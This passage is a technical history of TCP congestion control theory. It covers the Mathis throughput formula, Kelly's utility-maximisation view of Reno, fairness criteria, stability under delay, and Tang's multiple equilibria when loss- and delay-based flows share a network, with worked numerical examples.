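Mathis and colleagues reconstructed an example in which two flows shared a drop-tail link and their path delays differed by only about 5 milliseconds. A packet left the queue every 10 milliseconds, and the second flow's packets tended to arrive just in time to take its place. The first flow halved its window about once every 80 packets and the second about once every 1,000. Their rates were 133 and 648 kilobits per second. The formula predicted 638 for the second flow when given that flow's own loss rate, but about 280 for each flow when given the loss rate of the whole link. When the simulated router dropped packets at random before the queue filled, the rates were 430 and 368.

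The p in the formula should be the number of window halvings per packet, because losses often come in bursts and newer versions of TCP halve the window only once for all the losses in one round trip. Philip, Ware and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale*, ran up to 5,000 flows through one link and found a median error of at most 10% when p counted halvings, but 45 to 55% when it counted lost packets.

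The formula is also meant for long flows with a steady loss rate and plenty of data to send. Mathis and colleagues estimate that, at a loss rate of 1/256, a flow needs roughly 1,000 packets, or 1.5 megabytes, to settle down after slow start. Its steady window is about 16 packets, but slow start can take it to around 256 before the first drop. Many transfers are over before they settle. Clegg (2013) fitted formulas of this kind to several billion packets of recorded traffic. A flow's RTT and length predicted its speed well, but its loss rate was hardly relevant. Many of the flows were short or were limited by something other than congestion, such as a video service that sent no faster than its viewers watched. *Deprecating The TCP Macroscopic Model* (2019), by Mathis and Mahdavi, who helped derive the formula, calls it nearly obsolete.

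### The links' half of the loop

So far the loss rate has been an input. That is reasonable for a single small flow on a busy link, but the loss rate depends on how fast everyone sends. Sending can also change the RTT. The transfers that Mathis and colleagues ran to their second site raised the average RTT on that path from 82 to 461 milliseconds.

A second relation must therefore give the loss at a link as a function of the total rate arriving there. In the simplest version, which Roughan uses, a link drops any traffic that exceeds its capacity. If the flows send 1,100 packets per second into a link that carries 1,000, the link drops 100 of them each second, or about 9%.

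If two flows with RTTs of 0.1 second share a link of 1,000 packets per second, the sawtooth formula and the link's capacity together imply a loss rate of about 0.06%. At that rate, the flows send just over 1,000 packets per second in total, and the link drops the small excess. If the loss rate were 0.1%, they would send only 775, and the link would drop nothing. If it were 0.04%, they would send 1,225, and the link would drop 18% of them, far more than 0.04%.

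With 20 flows, each window must be about a tenth as large, so the loss rate must be nearly a hundred times as high, at 5.4%. At that rate, timeouts matter and the simple formula overestimates throughput.

The loop can also absorb a disturbance. Mathis and colleagues consider a home user whose modem is the bottleneck. The user's window stays at about five packets because the modem's queue drops about 4% of packets. If a distant link begins to drop 3% of all packets, the modem's queue drops fewer, and the download continues at nearly the same speed. For a university user on a fast connection, nothing offsets the new losses. With small packets and an RTT of 0.1 second, the same 3% loss rate limits the transfer to about 250 kilobits per second, so a gigabyte takes more than eight hours.

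The sender's formula holds for both outcomes that Reno's code allowed in the running example. When all three flows halve their windows together, they average 375 packets per second and have equal loss rates. When the links fill alternately, flow 0 averages 250 packets per second and the others 500. Flow 0 then loses about one packet in 417, and the others lose about one in 1,667. Its loss rate is therefore four times theirs, and its sending rate is half theirs.

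Now suppose instead that each link drops the same small fraction of every flow's packets. Flow 0 crosses two links and loses twice as large a fraction as the others, so its rate is 1/√2 of theirs. Since both links are full, flow 0 gets 414 packets per second and flows 1 and 2 get 586 each. Mathis and colleagues derive the general result. Where a long flow meets one short flow on each of n congested links, its share of each link is

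1 / (1 + √n × RTT of long flow / RTT of short flow)

This agrees with Floyd's 1991 analysis, and the disputed constant cancels out. A flow that crosses more links usually also has a longer RTT. If flow 0's RTT were twice that of the others, its rate would fall from 414 to 261. *Allocation of Bandwidth by TCP* (Wischik, 2009) includes an interactive model of a network with two links and three flows, where readers can change the capacities and RTTs and see the rates and loss rates adjust together.

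### Different code that obeys the same formula

A sender can satisfy the formula without halving its window. Suppose it adds a quarter of a packet per round trip and cuts its window by an eighth at each loss. In the fluid model the balance is 1/4 = pw²/8, which again gives w = √2/√p. This sender has the same average rate as Reno, but its window varies much less.

Smaller swings in sending rate help live audio and video, which suffer when the rate suddenly halves. In 1997 Jamshid Mahdavi and Sally Floyd proposed that such traffic should be "TCP-friendly", meaning that over time it would take no more capacity than a TCP flow under the same conditions. The formula could be used to calculate that limit, and Padhye and colleagues were already planning to build a protocol around their version.

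Floyd, Mark Handley, Jitendra Padhye and Jörg Widmer published a design of this kind in 2000, which became known as TCP-Friendly Rate Control. The receiver keeps a running average of the number of packets between losses, treating all losses within one round trip as a single event, and regularly reports the resulting loss rate. The sender measures the RTT, puts both numbers into the extended formula, and sends at about the resulting rate. Reno follows the formula only on average, whereas this sender uses it directly to calculate its rate. Researchers have since called such a relation between congestion and sending rate a "contract".

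Two senders that follow the same formula can still get unequal shares of a link. A smooth sender and a bursty one may lose different fractions of their packets at the same drop-tail queue, in which case the formula gives different rates for them. They also respond to a new flow at different speeds. Reno halves its window within about one round trip of a loss, while a sender that averages over several losses slows down more gradually.

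## 1997 to 2003: the discovery that the network maximises something

The throughput formula gives one flow's rate at a given loss rate. In a network, each flow's rate affects the losses of the others, so the formula alone doesn't determine the rates they will all settle on. In the late 1990s, Frank Kelly found a way to determine those rates by solving an optimisation problem.

### How Kelly came to the question

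Kelly worked on telephone networks before he turned to the Internet. In the early 1990s he joined telephone companies and other academics to try to design networks that would carry every kind of traffic. Many telecommunications engineers thought packet networks could never grow as large as the telephone network, while computer scientists thought they could. According to *Design and optimization of communication networks*, which the University of Cambridge prepared for a national assessment of research, the two groups "spoke different languages".

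Jacobson's 1988 paper, in its discussion of retransmission timers, cites work by the mathematical scientists David Aldous, Bruce Hajek and Kelly on computers that share a channel by trying to send at random times. According to the University of Cambridge account, this citation first prompted Kelly to consider whether the Internet's algorithms could be studied as a distributed way of solving one large optimisation problem.

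### Results about idealised algorithms

Kelly's *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic* (1997) assumes that each user decides how much to pay per second, and that the network gives more capacity to those who pay more. Like the other first results, it was not about Reno. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a reading list from Sally Floyd's research centre in Berkeley, summarises Kelly's result: if utilities are concave, the users' total utility is greatest when the network shares its resources in proportion to what they choose to pay. The network can do this without information about anyone's utility function.

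A year later, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed rules that could produce such a division. In the first kind of rule, the senders adjust their rates:

change in rate per second = κ × (w − x × P)

Here x is the flow's rate and P is the total price along its path, meaning the fraction of its packets that come back with a congestion signal. w sets how fast the rate grows when there are no signals, and κ sets the speed of the whole adjustment. A sender can follow this rule by counting its own signals, which arrive at x × P per second. The rate stops changing at x = w/P. Kelly and colleagues proved that a network of such senders converges, from any starting rates, to the rates that maximise the sum of w × log x over all flows, minus a penalty for congestion.

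In the second kind of rule, the links adjust their prices and the senders respond at once. Steven Low and David Lapsley studied a version of this in *Optimization Flow Control* (1999). Kelly's *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (2003) describes it as a special case of his own scheme. A link's price rises while more traffic arrives than the link can carry, falls while less arrives, and never goes below zero. This rule automates the trial and error that replaced a price of 0.020 or 0.025 with 0.0224 in the one-link example. It maximises total utility within hard capacity limits, without trading utility off against a congestion cost. The best rates are unique, but the prices may not be. For example, if a single flow crosses two equally fast links in a row, only the sum of their prices affects its rate.

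Both kinds of rule resemble TCP, but neither is Reno. Under both Kelly's sender rule and Reno, a flow that sends twice as fast gets twice as many signals. Under Kelly's rule, each signal still reduces the flow's rate by the same amount, but under Reno the reduction per signal also doubles, because the flow halves a window that is twice as large. Doubling the loss rate therefore halves the sending rate under Kelly's rule, whereas Reno's sending rate halves only when the loss rate quadruples. *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) mentions a related finding by Hurley, Le Boudec and Thiran that when feedback grows with the sending rate, additive increase and multiplicative decrease do not lead to the allocation that maximises the sum of logarithms. The theorems of 1998 and 1999 established that simple local rules can maximise a network-wide total, but they did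 not establish whether the rules already running on the Internet did so.

### Reading a utility off Reno's formula

Kunniyur and Srikant (2003), in *End-to-End Congestion Control Schemes*, chose their method so that TCP would be a special case of it. They had presented a first version in 2000, and Kelly published a similar analysis in 2001. The derivation needs only the throughput formula, here with the constant √2 from the fluid model:

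x = √2 / (RTT × √p)

Solving for p gives the loss rate at which a flow settles at the rate x:

p = 2 / (RTT² × x²)

Now suppose that the loss rate is a price. A buyer who maximises utility minus payment keeps buying until one more unit adds exactly as much utility as it costs, so the price at which someone buys x units equals the slope of their utility curve at x. If a Reno flow is such a buyer, the slope of its utility curve is 2/(RTT² × x²), and integrating gives the curve itself:

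U(x) = −2 / (RTT² × x)

With an RTT of 0.1 second, this is −200/x. The utility is −2 at 100 packets per second, −1 at 200 and −0.5 at 400, so it rises with the rate, but more slowly at higher rates. The negative values don't matter because only differences in utility affect which rates are best.

Since 1/x is the time a flow takes per packet, flows with equal RTTs that maximise the sum of these utilities also minimise the sum of their times per packet. If each flow had a file of the same size to send and the rates stayed constant, this would minimise the sum of their transfer times. Kunniyur and Srikant call this criterion "minimum potential delay".

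The factor 1/RTT² is a weight that nobody chose on its merits, and it makes a flow with twice the RTT count a quarter as much. In Kelly's example, a user can fetch a file from a nearby cache, across two short congested links, or from a distant one, across one short congested link and a long empty one. TCP is faster from the nearby cache once the long link's RTT is about two and a half times that of a short link, even though that route uses scarce capacity on two links instead of one. Kelly expected such choices to leave long links underused and short ones overbuilt.

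Any smooth formula for one flow can be turned into a utility in this way. The discovery lies in what happens when many flows share many links. In the running example, the rates maximise the sum of utilities if they satisfy these conditions, where U′ stands for the slope of a utility curve:

U₀′(x₀) = price of a + price of b

U₁′(x₁) = price of a

U₂′(x₂) = price of b

Also, no link may carry more than its capacity, and a link's price may be above zero only if the link is full. If the utilities are concave, these conditions are necessary and sufficient, and only one set of rates satisfies them.

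Replacing each link's price with its loss rate turns the three equations into the throughput formula for the three flows. The condition on prices then holds because a link drops packets only when it is full. Senders that follow the formula and links that drop their excess traffic therefore meet every condition for the maximum, whatever the programmers intended.

The equation for flow 0 assumes that losses add along a path, which is only approximately true. Kelly found in 2001 that the result does not depend on this approximation. If a link's price is −ln(1 − p) instead of p, the prices add exactly as long as drops at different links are independent, and the network maximises a slightly different sum. He also made a correction for the packets that get lost, since their acknowledgements never arrive to enlarge the window. The utility then becomes

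U(x) = (√2 / RTT) × arctan(x × RTT / √2)

At a window of 41 packets, the slopes of the two utility curves differ by about 0.1%. At a window of 3 packets, the slopes themselves are 18% and 22%, but Reno spends much of its time in timeouts at windows that small, and neither curve accounts for timeouts.

The argument depends more on each link dropping the same fraction of every flow's packets. When the two links in the running example fill alternately and flow 0 gets only 250 packets per second, all three flows still obey the formula, but each link drops flow 0's packets at twice the rate of the other flow's. No single number can then serve as the link's price, so the argument fails.

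Kunniyur and Srikant also allow for losses not caused by congestion, such as errors on a radio link. Suppose flow 1 ends at a laptop whose wireless connection loses 0.1% of its packets. The formula then limits flow 1 to 447 packets per second even if link a drops nothing. Flows 0 and 2 split link b evenly, at 500 each, which leaves 53 packets per second of link a's capacity unused. These rates still maximise a sum of utilities, but flow 1's utility is lower by 0.001 for every packet per second it sends, so the radio errors act as a penalty on its sending rate.

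In 2003 Low published a duality model that applied this reading to both several TCP variants and the routers' queues. In the model, senders adjust the rates and queues adjust the prices. A queue grows while traffic exceeds the link's capacity, shrinks while traffic falls below it, and can't be less than empty. Prices behave the same way in Low and Lapsley's algorithm, so routers had been computing prices for decades by storing packets. One of the variants was TCP Vegas, a version from the 1990s that responds to queueing delay instead of loss. The price a Vegas sender detects is the time its packets spend waiting, and its utility is the logarithm of its rate.

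### The running example from both ends

Suppose a planner wants to maximise total utility in the running example. Both links should be full, so if flow 0 gets x₀, the others get 1,000 − x₀ each. The total is

−200/x₀ − 400/(1,000 − x₀)

It is largest where its slope is zero:

200/x₀² = 400/(1,000 − x₀)²

Taking square roots gives 1,000 − x₀ = √2 × x₀, so x₀ is 1,000/(1 + √2), or about 414 packets per second. Flows 1 and 2 get about 586 each. At these rates the total utility is −1.166, compared with −1.2 when every flow gets 500 and −2.44 when flow 0 gets 100.

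The senders reach the same rates without a planner, since the throughput formula also gives 414 and 586 when both links are full and drop the same fraction of every flow's packets. Applied to flow 1, the formula gives a loss rate of 200/586² = 0.00058, or about 0.058%, on each link. Flow 0 loses about 0.117%.

This loss rate is also a Lagrange multiplier. If link a could carry ten more packets per second, the best possible total would rise by about 0.006, ten times the loss rate of 0.00058.

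The purpose level is convenient for predicting the effects of a change to the network. Suppose an operator doubles the capacity of link b to 2,000. In the solution to the new maximisation problem, flow 2's rate rises from 586 to 1,514 and flow 0's from 414 to 486. Flow 1's rate falls from 586 to 514, even though it doesn't use link b. The loss rate drops to 0.009% on link b and rises to 0.076% on link a, because flow 0 now loses fewer packets on b and so sends more traffic over a.

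### Where Reno's split lies among the fair ones

Whether 414 is a fair rate for flow 0 is debatable. Mo and Walrand call the fair allocation for a network of the same shape "a matter of controversy". One possible standard is max-min fairness, under which a flow's rate can rise only by reducing the rate of a flow that has no more than it does. In the running example, every flow gets 500 under this standard. But flow 0 then uses twice as much capacity as either of the others, since it takes 500 on each link.

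Kelly introduced the criterion of proportional fairness, which an allocation meets if no other possible allocation would bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Here the proportionally fair allocation gives 333 packets per second to flow 0 and 667 to each of the others. Reno's split of 414 and 586 does not meet the criterion, because moving to 333 and 667 would reduce flow 0's rate by about 20% but raise each of the other two by about 14%.

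Mo and Walrand put these criteria into a single family. Each flow's utility is

x^(1−α) / (1 − α)

or log x if α is 1. The number α determines how strongly the allocation favours slow flows. At α = 2 the utility is −1/x, which is Reno's apart from the weight 2/RTT². For the running example, the best rate for flow 0 is 1,000/(1 + 2^(1/α)), which gives:

| α | Criterion | Flow 0 | Flows 1 and 2, each | Packets delivered per second |
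|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Maximum throughput | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1/2 | Square-root utility | 200 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 333 | 667 | 1,667 |
| 2 | Reno, with equal RTTs | 414 | 586 | 1,586 |
| Very large | Max-min fairness | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

As α increases, flow 0 gets more and the network delivers less. Reno falls between proportional and max-min fairness. Shah and Wischik recommend teaching students the family partly because it shows that somebody has to choose a point on this scale, and that in general no point is best for both throughput and equality. Reno's designers were trying to keep the network stable, and they chose a point without knowing the scale existed.

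A different algorithm can lead to a different point. Mo and Walrand designed one in which each sender estimates how many of its own packets are waiting in queues and adjusts its window to hold that number at a target. Queueing delay now acts as the price, and the rates are proportionally fair if all the targets are equal. In the running example, a target of 10 packets per flow is met when each queue delays packets by 15 milliseconds. Flow 1 then has 667 × 0.015 = 10 packets waiting, and flow 0, which waits in two queues, has 333 × 0.030 = 10.

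They simulated five flows with different path lengths that shared a bottleneck. The fastest flow was about 1.3 times as fast as the slowest under their algorithm, and about 3.1 times as fast under Reno. Reno's formula correctly predicts that the flow with the shortest path is the fastest. However, the flow with the longest path came second, which the formula cannot explain if all five had the same loss rate. The assumption of a common price is probably poor with so few flows.

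### Why the rates move towards the optimum

So far the argument covers only rates that have stopped changing. The fluid model also describes how they get there. A Reno window changes by 1 − pw²/2 packets per round trip on average. The window is RTT × x, and there are 1/RTT round trips per second, so the rate changes by

dx/dt = 1/RTT² − px²/2

which we can also write as

dx/dt = (x²/2) × (2/(RTT² × x²) − p)

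The first term in the last pair of brackets is the slope of the flow's utility curve, and the second is the loss rate on its path. A flow speeds up when the utility gained from another packet per second exceeds the loss rate, and slows down when that gain is smaller.

The objective for the whole network is the sum of the flows' utilities minus a penalty for each link. The penalty depends on the total traffic arriving at the link, and its slope is the link's loss rate, so it is zero until the link is full and then rises more and more steeply. If one flow sends slightly faster, its utility rises at the rate 2/(RTT² × x²), and the penalties rise at the rate p, the sum of the loss rates on its path. The last pair of brackets is therefore the slope of this objective with respect to that flow's rate. The sender responds only to its own rate, RTT and losses, which are enough to determine the slope.

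Each flow therefore moves uphill along its own axis. The height of the shared objective changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all flows, of

(x²/2) × (slope in that flow's direction)²

None of these terms can be negative, so the objective never falls. It stops rising only when every slope is zero, which happens only at its single peak because the objective is concave. Kelly proved convergence for his models of TCP by finding a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that moves in one direction until a system comes to rest.

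Suppose all three flows in the running example start at 500 packets per second and each link drops 0.08% of packets. For flows 1 and 2 the slope is zero, since 200/500² is also 0.08%. Flow 0 loses 0.16%, so its rate falls by 125,000 × 0.0008 = 100 packets per second, every second. As it slows down, both links become less congested and flows 1 and 2 speed up, until flow 0 reaches 414 packets per second and the other two reach 586.

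Reno changes each rate in proportion to its slope multiplied by x²/2, whereas *steepest ascent*, a standard numerical method, uses the slope alone. Shah and Wischik compare the two methods and point out that Reno makes smaller adjustments when the RTT is long, which helps to keep the network stable. Any positive multiplier would lead to the same peak, so different code could serve the same purpose.

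The 2003 paper extends the proof to a broad class of rules for increasing and decreasing the window. It covers only congestion avoidance, not slow start. Kelly also mentions that updates to the congestion window account for less than 1% of the TCP code in Linux.

### What can disturb the climb

The penalties only approximate hard capacities. A link that drops only its excess traffic gives no signal until traffic exceeds its capacity, so the penalised objective peaks slightly beyond the links' limits. In the running example, the flows send 1,000.6 packets per second into each link, a negligible excess. With the fluid model's constant, twenty flows on one such link together send 1,074 packets per second and lose about 6.9% of them. Kunniyur and Srikant proved that the optimum with penalties approaches the one with hard capacities as the weight on losses relative to utility grows.

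The penalty can also be far smaller than the damage. When a link is already overloaded, one more packet per second causes one more loss per second, but the penalty that senders respond to in the running example is only 0.058% of that. This does little harm when routes are fixed, because no flow can gain without another losing, but it can matter a great deal when flows can choose their routes. Kelly constructed a network in which connections choose whichever path gives fewer congestion signals, and adding a fast new link lowers everyone's throughput. Dietrich Braess had described the same paradox for road traffic in 1968.

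Delay is a more serious problem for the convergence proof, which assumes that senders learn about losses immediately. Their information is actually up to one round trip old. If many senders speed up together, they keep speeding up after the link has overflowed, then keep slowing down after it has recovered. Whether these swings die out depends on how strongly the senders react and how sharply the loss rate responds to traffic.

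Kelly's 2003 paper gives a condition for stability, due to the Cambridge engineer Glenn Vinnicombe. Let β be the percentage by which a link's loss rate rises when its traffic rises by 1%. Small disturbances die out if, for every flow,

packets added to the window per acknowledgement < π / (2β)

Each sender can satisfy this condition on its own, without knowing how many flows or links there are. Reno adds 1/window per acknowledgement, so its window must be larger than 2β/π, or at least 13 packets if β is 20. Small windows can violate the condition, and they tend to occur when many flows share one link. In the borderline case, all the flows on a link rise and fall together in a cycle of four round trips.

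For links that merely drop their excess, however, β is enormous. In the running example a load 1% above capacity would raise the loss rate from 0.058% to about 1%. A footnote to the corrected version of Kelly's paper works out the condition for such links:

window × number of full links on the path < π

Flow 0 has a window of 41 packets and crosses two full links, so its product is 83. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it does not prove that the rates will oscillate. But in the simplest case, identical flows on one link, solutions of the linearised equations oscillate whenever the window exceeds a few packets. The purpose then describes at best the averages around which the rates oscillate. If the flows oscillate in step, even the averages can differ from those the purpose gives, as when all three flows in the running example halve their windows together and get 375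 packets per second each.

In the same footnote, Kelly withdraws a claim from the original paper. He had argued that full queues help stabilise the network, because they lengthen RTTs and so enlarge windows. R. Srikant pointed out that this argument assumed the wrong kind of link. When losses come from an overflowing queue, larger windows make the condition harder to meet. Kelly then suggested that queues may instead help by keeping windows large enough and losses rare enough to avoid timeouts.

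Delay also limits how freely engineers can change what the network maximises. To remove Reno's bias against long paths, a sender could increase its window each round trip by an amount proportional to RTT², which takes the RTT out of the utility function. The maximum then falls at the desired rates, but on a path with a long RTT and a low rate the sender reacts too strongly to outdated feedback, and the rates may never settle there.

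Even without delay, the rates keep fluctuating, because a sender receives discrete losses at irregular times rather than a continuous signal. Kelly's equations for this noise imply that when many flows share a link, the standard deviation of a Reno flow's rate is about 35% of its average. The percentage is the same for fast and slow flows, consistent with Ott's finding that the distribution of window sizes has the same shape at different loss rates. Kelly credits Vinnicombe with showing that stability under delay depends on the rule for increasing the window, and Ott with showing that the noise depends mainly on the rule for decreasing it.

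Finally, the peak moves whenever a flow starts or stops. If flow 2 finishes, the best rates for flows 0 and 1 become 500 each, and the climb starts again from the current rates. Even reaching each new peak quickly would not guarantee good use of the network over time. Shah and Wischik describe a case in which flows that use only link a alternate with flows that use only link b, each starting as soon as the last one ends. The one active flow always gets a whole link, which is the best possible allocation for the flows present, but if all the files are the same size, each link is idle half the time. If flows instead arrive at random and independently, an idealised TCP can handle any average demand below the capacity of every link.

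## 2005 to 2010: networks with no single purpose, and the question of whose purpose it is

The argument that Reno flows maximise a sum of utilities treats a link's loss rate as the link's price, so it holds only if every flow on the link responds to loss. By the early 2000s, some flows responded to queueing delay instead. These flows used TCP Vegas or FAST, an algorithm that a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) developed for very fast links. Linux also began to let users choose between several algorithms. In 2005 Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Network Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols*, worked out what can happen when flows that respond to different signals share a network.

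### One constraint, one multiplier

In the planner's problem, each link has one capacity constraint and so one Lagrange multiplier, and the slope of a flow's utility curve must equal the sum of the multipliers along its path. A Reno flow settles where its slope equals the loss rate on its path, while a FAST flow settles where its slope equals the queueing delay. If both flows cross the same link, its multiplier would have to equal both its loss rate and its delay. Tang and colleagues attribute the breakdown to this conflict, since "there cannot be more than one Lagrange multiplier at each link".

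Converting delays into loss rates repairs the argument for a single link. If the link drops 0.2% of packets when its queue delays them by 10 milliseconds (0.01 second), multiplying the FAST flows' utilities by 0.2 makes the conversion. But the conversion factor depends on the router, because a short queue overflows more often than a long one and delays packets less. When routers differ, no single factor is right for the whole network.

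### Three links, three equilibria

The running example is too small to show the worst consequence. In his doctoral thesis, *Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols* (2006), Tang proves that a network with at most two full links has only one equilibrium when each flow responds to one signal, whichever signal that is. Tang and his colleagues therefore use three links in a row.

Suppose the outer links carry 1,000 packets per second each and the middle link carries 1,500. A Reno flow with an RTT of 0.1 second crosses all three. Two FAST flows each cross the middle link and one outer link. Like Mo and Walrand's algorithm, FAST holds a fixed number of its own packets in queues, here 10, so its rate is 10 divided by the queueing delay. The middle router has a short queue and drops 0.2% of packets for every 10 milliseconds of delay. The outer routers have long queues and drop only about 0.003%.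 Three sets of rates then satisfy every sender and every link:

| Full links | Each FAST flow | Reno flow | Traffic on each outer link | Traffic on the middle link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle only | 625 | 250 | 875 | 1,500 |
| Both outer links | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| All three | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The first two equilibria sustain themselves. In one, the middle link is full and its heavy losses slow the Reno flow, which leaves spare capacity on the outer links. In the other, the outer links are full and their long queues slow the FAST flows, which leaves spare capacity on the middle link.

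No fixed sum of increasing, concave utilities can have its maximum at both of these points. If one did, concavity would make the total at least as high at the rates halfway between them, 412.5 for each FAST flow and 525 for the Reno flow. But those rates leave spare capacity on every link, so raising them would increase the total above the supposed maximum.

Tang and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists under mild assumptions. They had no maximisation problem to rely on, so they treated the links as players in a game, in which each link sets its price to bring its traffic as close as possible to its capacity. A theorem of John Nash then guarantees a set of prices at which no link can do better by changing only its own.

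They also proved that in almost all networks the number of equilibria is finite and odd. "Almost all" means that if link capacities are chosen at random, the probability of an exception is zero. The paper includes one such exception, a three-link network with infinitely many equilibria. To prove that the number is odd, they labeled each equilibrium +1 or −1, according to how traffic responds to small price changes around it. A theorem from topology shows that the labels add up to 1, so there must be an odd number of them.

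A stable equilibrium, one to which the network returns after a small disturbance, always has the label +1. If there are several equilibria, at least one must therefore be unstable. In the example, the third is unstable. If the middle queue grows a little, the Reno flow slows down and the outer queues shrink. The FAST flows then speed up and lengthen the middle queue further, and the network drifts towards the first equilibrium.

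The journal version, *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2007), adds the result that there is only one equilibrium if the exchange rates between signals are similar enough across the network. For three links and two signals, Tang shows that rates differing by at most a factor of two are similar enough. In the example, they differ by a factor of 64.

### Reno and FAST on a testbed

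Tang reports an experiment on a network of this shape, built from Linux computers and emulated routers. The outer links ran at 110 megabits per second (Mbps) with room for 800 packets in their queues, and the middle link at 150 Mbps with room for 150. Eight Reno flows crossed all three links, and two FAST flows used each of the shorter paths. The experimenters had modified FAST so that it ignored losses entirely. They ran the test 30 times with the FAST flows starting first and 30 times with the Reno flows starting first. The average totals, in Mbps, were:

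| Started first | FAST, first path | FAST, second path | Reno |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 52.0 | 61.1 | 26.6 |
| Reno | 13.3 | 13.4 | 92.7 |

The same computers on the same links divided the capacity in two very different ways, depending on which flows had started first. The standard deviations were all below 5 Mbps. The queue measurements also matched the theory, with a standing queue at the middle link in one case and at the outer links in the other.

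As a control, the experimenters repeated the test with only one algorithm at a time. When every flow used FAST, the flows on the long path got about 16 Mbps whichever group started first. When every flow used Reno, the long-path flows got 13.4 Mbps if the short flows started first and 21.4 Mbps if the short flows started last. Tang takes both results to confirm that a single algorithm gives a single equilibrium. The Reno results support this less well because the two figures differ by several standard deviations, but that difference is much smaller than the one between 26.6 and 92.7.

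Router settings also affect how flows share a link. Tang simulated one Reno flow and one FAST flow on a link of about 8,300 packets per second. With room for 400 packets in the queue, Reno averaged 5,400 packets per second and FAST 2,100. With room for 80, Reno averaged 600 and FAST 3,400. An operator could reverse which flow got more of the link by changing the size of the router's queue, without changing either sender's code.

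Tang's remedy makes FAST respond to loss as well, but slowly. Every two minutes, each FAST sender changes the number of packets it keeps in queues by up to 10%, based on the ratio of delay to loss on its path. Over the long run, all flows respond to the same measure of congestion. In the simulations, Reno's rate became about 1.4 times FAST's with the large queue and 1.3 times with the small one. On the three-link network, the starting order no longer affected the final rates.

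### What is left of the maximum

A weaker form of the purpose-level description still holds in mixed networks. Tang proves that every equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of the flows' utilities, but the weights depend on the equilibrium. In the three-link example, if the Reno flow's utility has a weight of 1, each FAST flow's has a weight of 0.2 at the first equilibrium and about 0.003 at the second. A theorist has to find the equilibrium rates before working out the weights, and so cannot use the weighted sum to predict those rates.

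It follows that at any equilibrium, no flow can gain without another losing. This is a low standard, as an example with two flows on one link shows. Suppose the first flow's utility is ten times the square root of its rate, and the second's is the square root of its rate. The split that maximizes total utility gives the first flow about 99% of the capacity. But if the first flow's signal is much stronger than the second's at the same level of congestion, the first flow gets almost nothing, and total utility falls to about a tenth of the maximum.

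Within each group of flows that respond to the same signal, the original result still holds. The FAST flows divide the capacity that Reno leaves them as if to maximise their own total utility, and the Reno flows do the same with the capacity that FAST leaves them. The division of capacity between the two groups can't be explained this way.

In *Game Theory for Heterogeneous Flow Control*, Tang and Andrew replaced the single planner with several players. Each player controls one kind of signal, such as loss or delay, at every link and sets it to maximise a total utility, taking the other signals as given. Every equilibrium of the network is also an equilibrium of this game. The game can also have equilibria that no real network could reach, because its players set loss and delay independently, while in a router both come from the same queue.

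Tang and Andrew also showed that the problem can arise when every sender runs Reno. A Reno flow's rate depends on its RTT as well as on loss, and the RTT includes queueing delay. In their example, each outer link carries 8,333 packets per second and can queue 1,000, while the middle link has no queue. When the queues are empty, the RTT is 3 milliseconds for the two flows on short paths and 100 milliseconds for the two flows that cross all three links. A full outer queue adds 120 milliseconds, which makes a short flow's RTT about forty times as long and keeps the flow slow. Tang and Andrew calculate that there are two equilibria if the middle link is between about 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast as the outer ones.

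The earlier derivation for Reno avoids this problem by treating each RTT as constant. This approximation is good when queues add little to the RTT, but poor for short paths with large queues.

### Losses without congestion

Maximisation within the links' capacities can also fail with a single flow. Suppose a Reno flow with an RTT of 0.1 second has a link of 1,000 packets per second to itself, and radio interference destroys 1% of its packets at random. The fluid formula gives a rate of

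√2 / (0.1 × √0.01) ≈ 141 packets per second

A planner would give the flow the link's full capacity of 1,000, since no other flow needs it. The sender cannot distinguish a packet lost to interference from one dropped by a full queue, so it keeps halving its window and leaves 86% of the link unused.

A link with spare capacity should have a price of zero, but this flow responds as if the price were 0.01. To fill the link, it would need a loss rate of 200/1,000², or 0.02%, a fiftieth of the actual rate. Tang and Andrew acknowledge in a footnote that damaged packets can set a lower bound on the loss rate, and that the optimum may require a price below that bound.

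Kunniyur and Srikant's penalty for radio errors gives the sum a maximum again, since −200/x − 0.01x peaks at x = 141. Unlike the weights in a mixed network, this penalty is known in advance, so one can predict the rate from the new sum. But the penalty does not represent harm to anyone else, because extra packets on an idle link delay no other flow. Doubling the link's capacity would also double the flow's rate in the original problem, but it makes no difference in the amended one.

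Seven such flows would send 141 packets per second each, or about 990 in total. An eighth would fill the link, and each flow would then get 125 packets per second. The queue would drop about 0.3% of packets, on top of the 1% lost to interference. Random loss therefore reduces throughput most when the link has the most spare capacity.

### Was TCP meant to maximise anything?

Theorists inferred Reno's utility from how senders behaved, not from what people want from their connections. From 2005 onwards, several engineers disputed the relevance of this utility.

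In *link between Kelly's control and TCP's AIMD* (additive increase, multiplicative decrease), a message to a mailing list for network researchers, David Reed (2005) objected to the search for objective functions. He wrote that TCP and the Internet "are not designed to maximize the utilization of the wires", and compared theorists who assumed otherwise to people who would call a highway optimal when cars crawl along at one mile per hour, an inch apart. He suggested a different objective, the probability that someone who wants to send a message or fetch a web page gets a service that costs less than it is worth to them. He added that well-run corporate networks typically use only 10% of their capacity at peak times.

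Malik (2005), in *link between Kelly's control and TCP's AIMD*, replied the same day that he had never seen a paper whose objective was to maximise utilisation. He said that a common aim was to minimise it, and that better models also limited delay. He agreed that most links were lightly used, but pointed out that a flow with a large enough window speeds up until some link becomes its bottleneck, and that link then determines the flow's performance.

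Reed's description does not fit Reno's implied objective very well, since in the running example Reno delivers about a fifth less traffic than the network could. His complaint about delay is harder to answer. A long queue does not reduce a utility that depends only on a flow's rate, and because that utility always increases with the rate, maximizing it fills every bottleneck. Reed is right about the designers' intentions, but Kelly's mathematics does not depend on them.

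### Briscoe's case against fairness between flows

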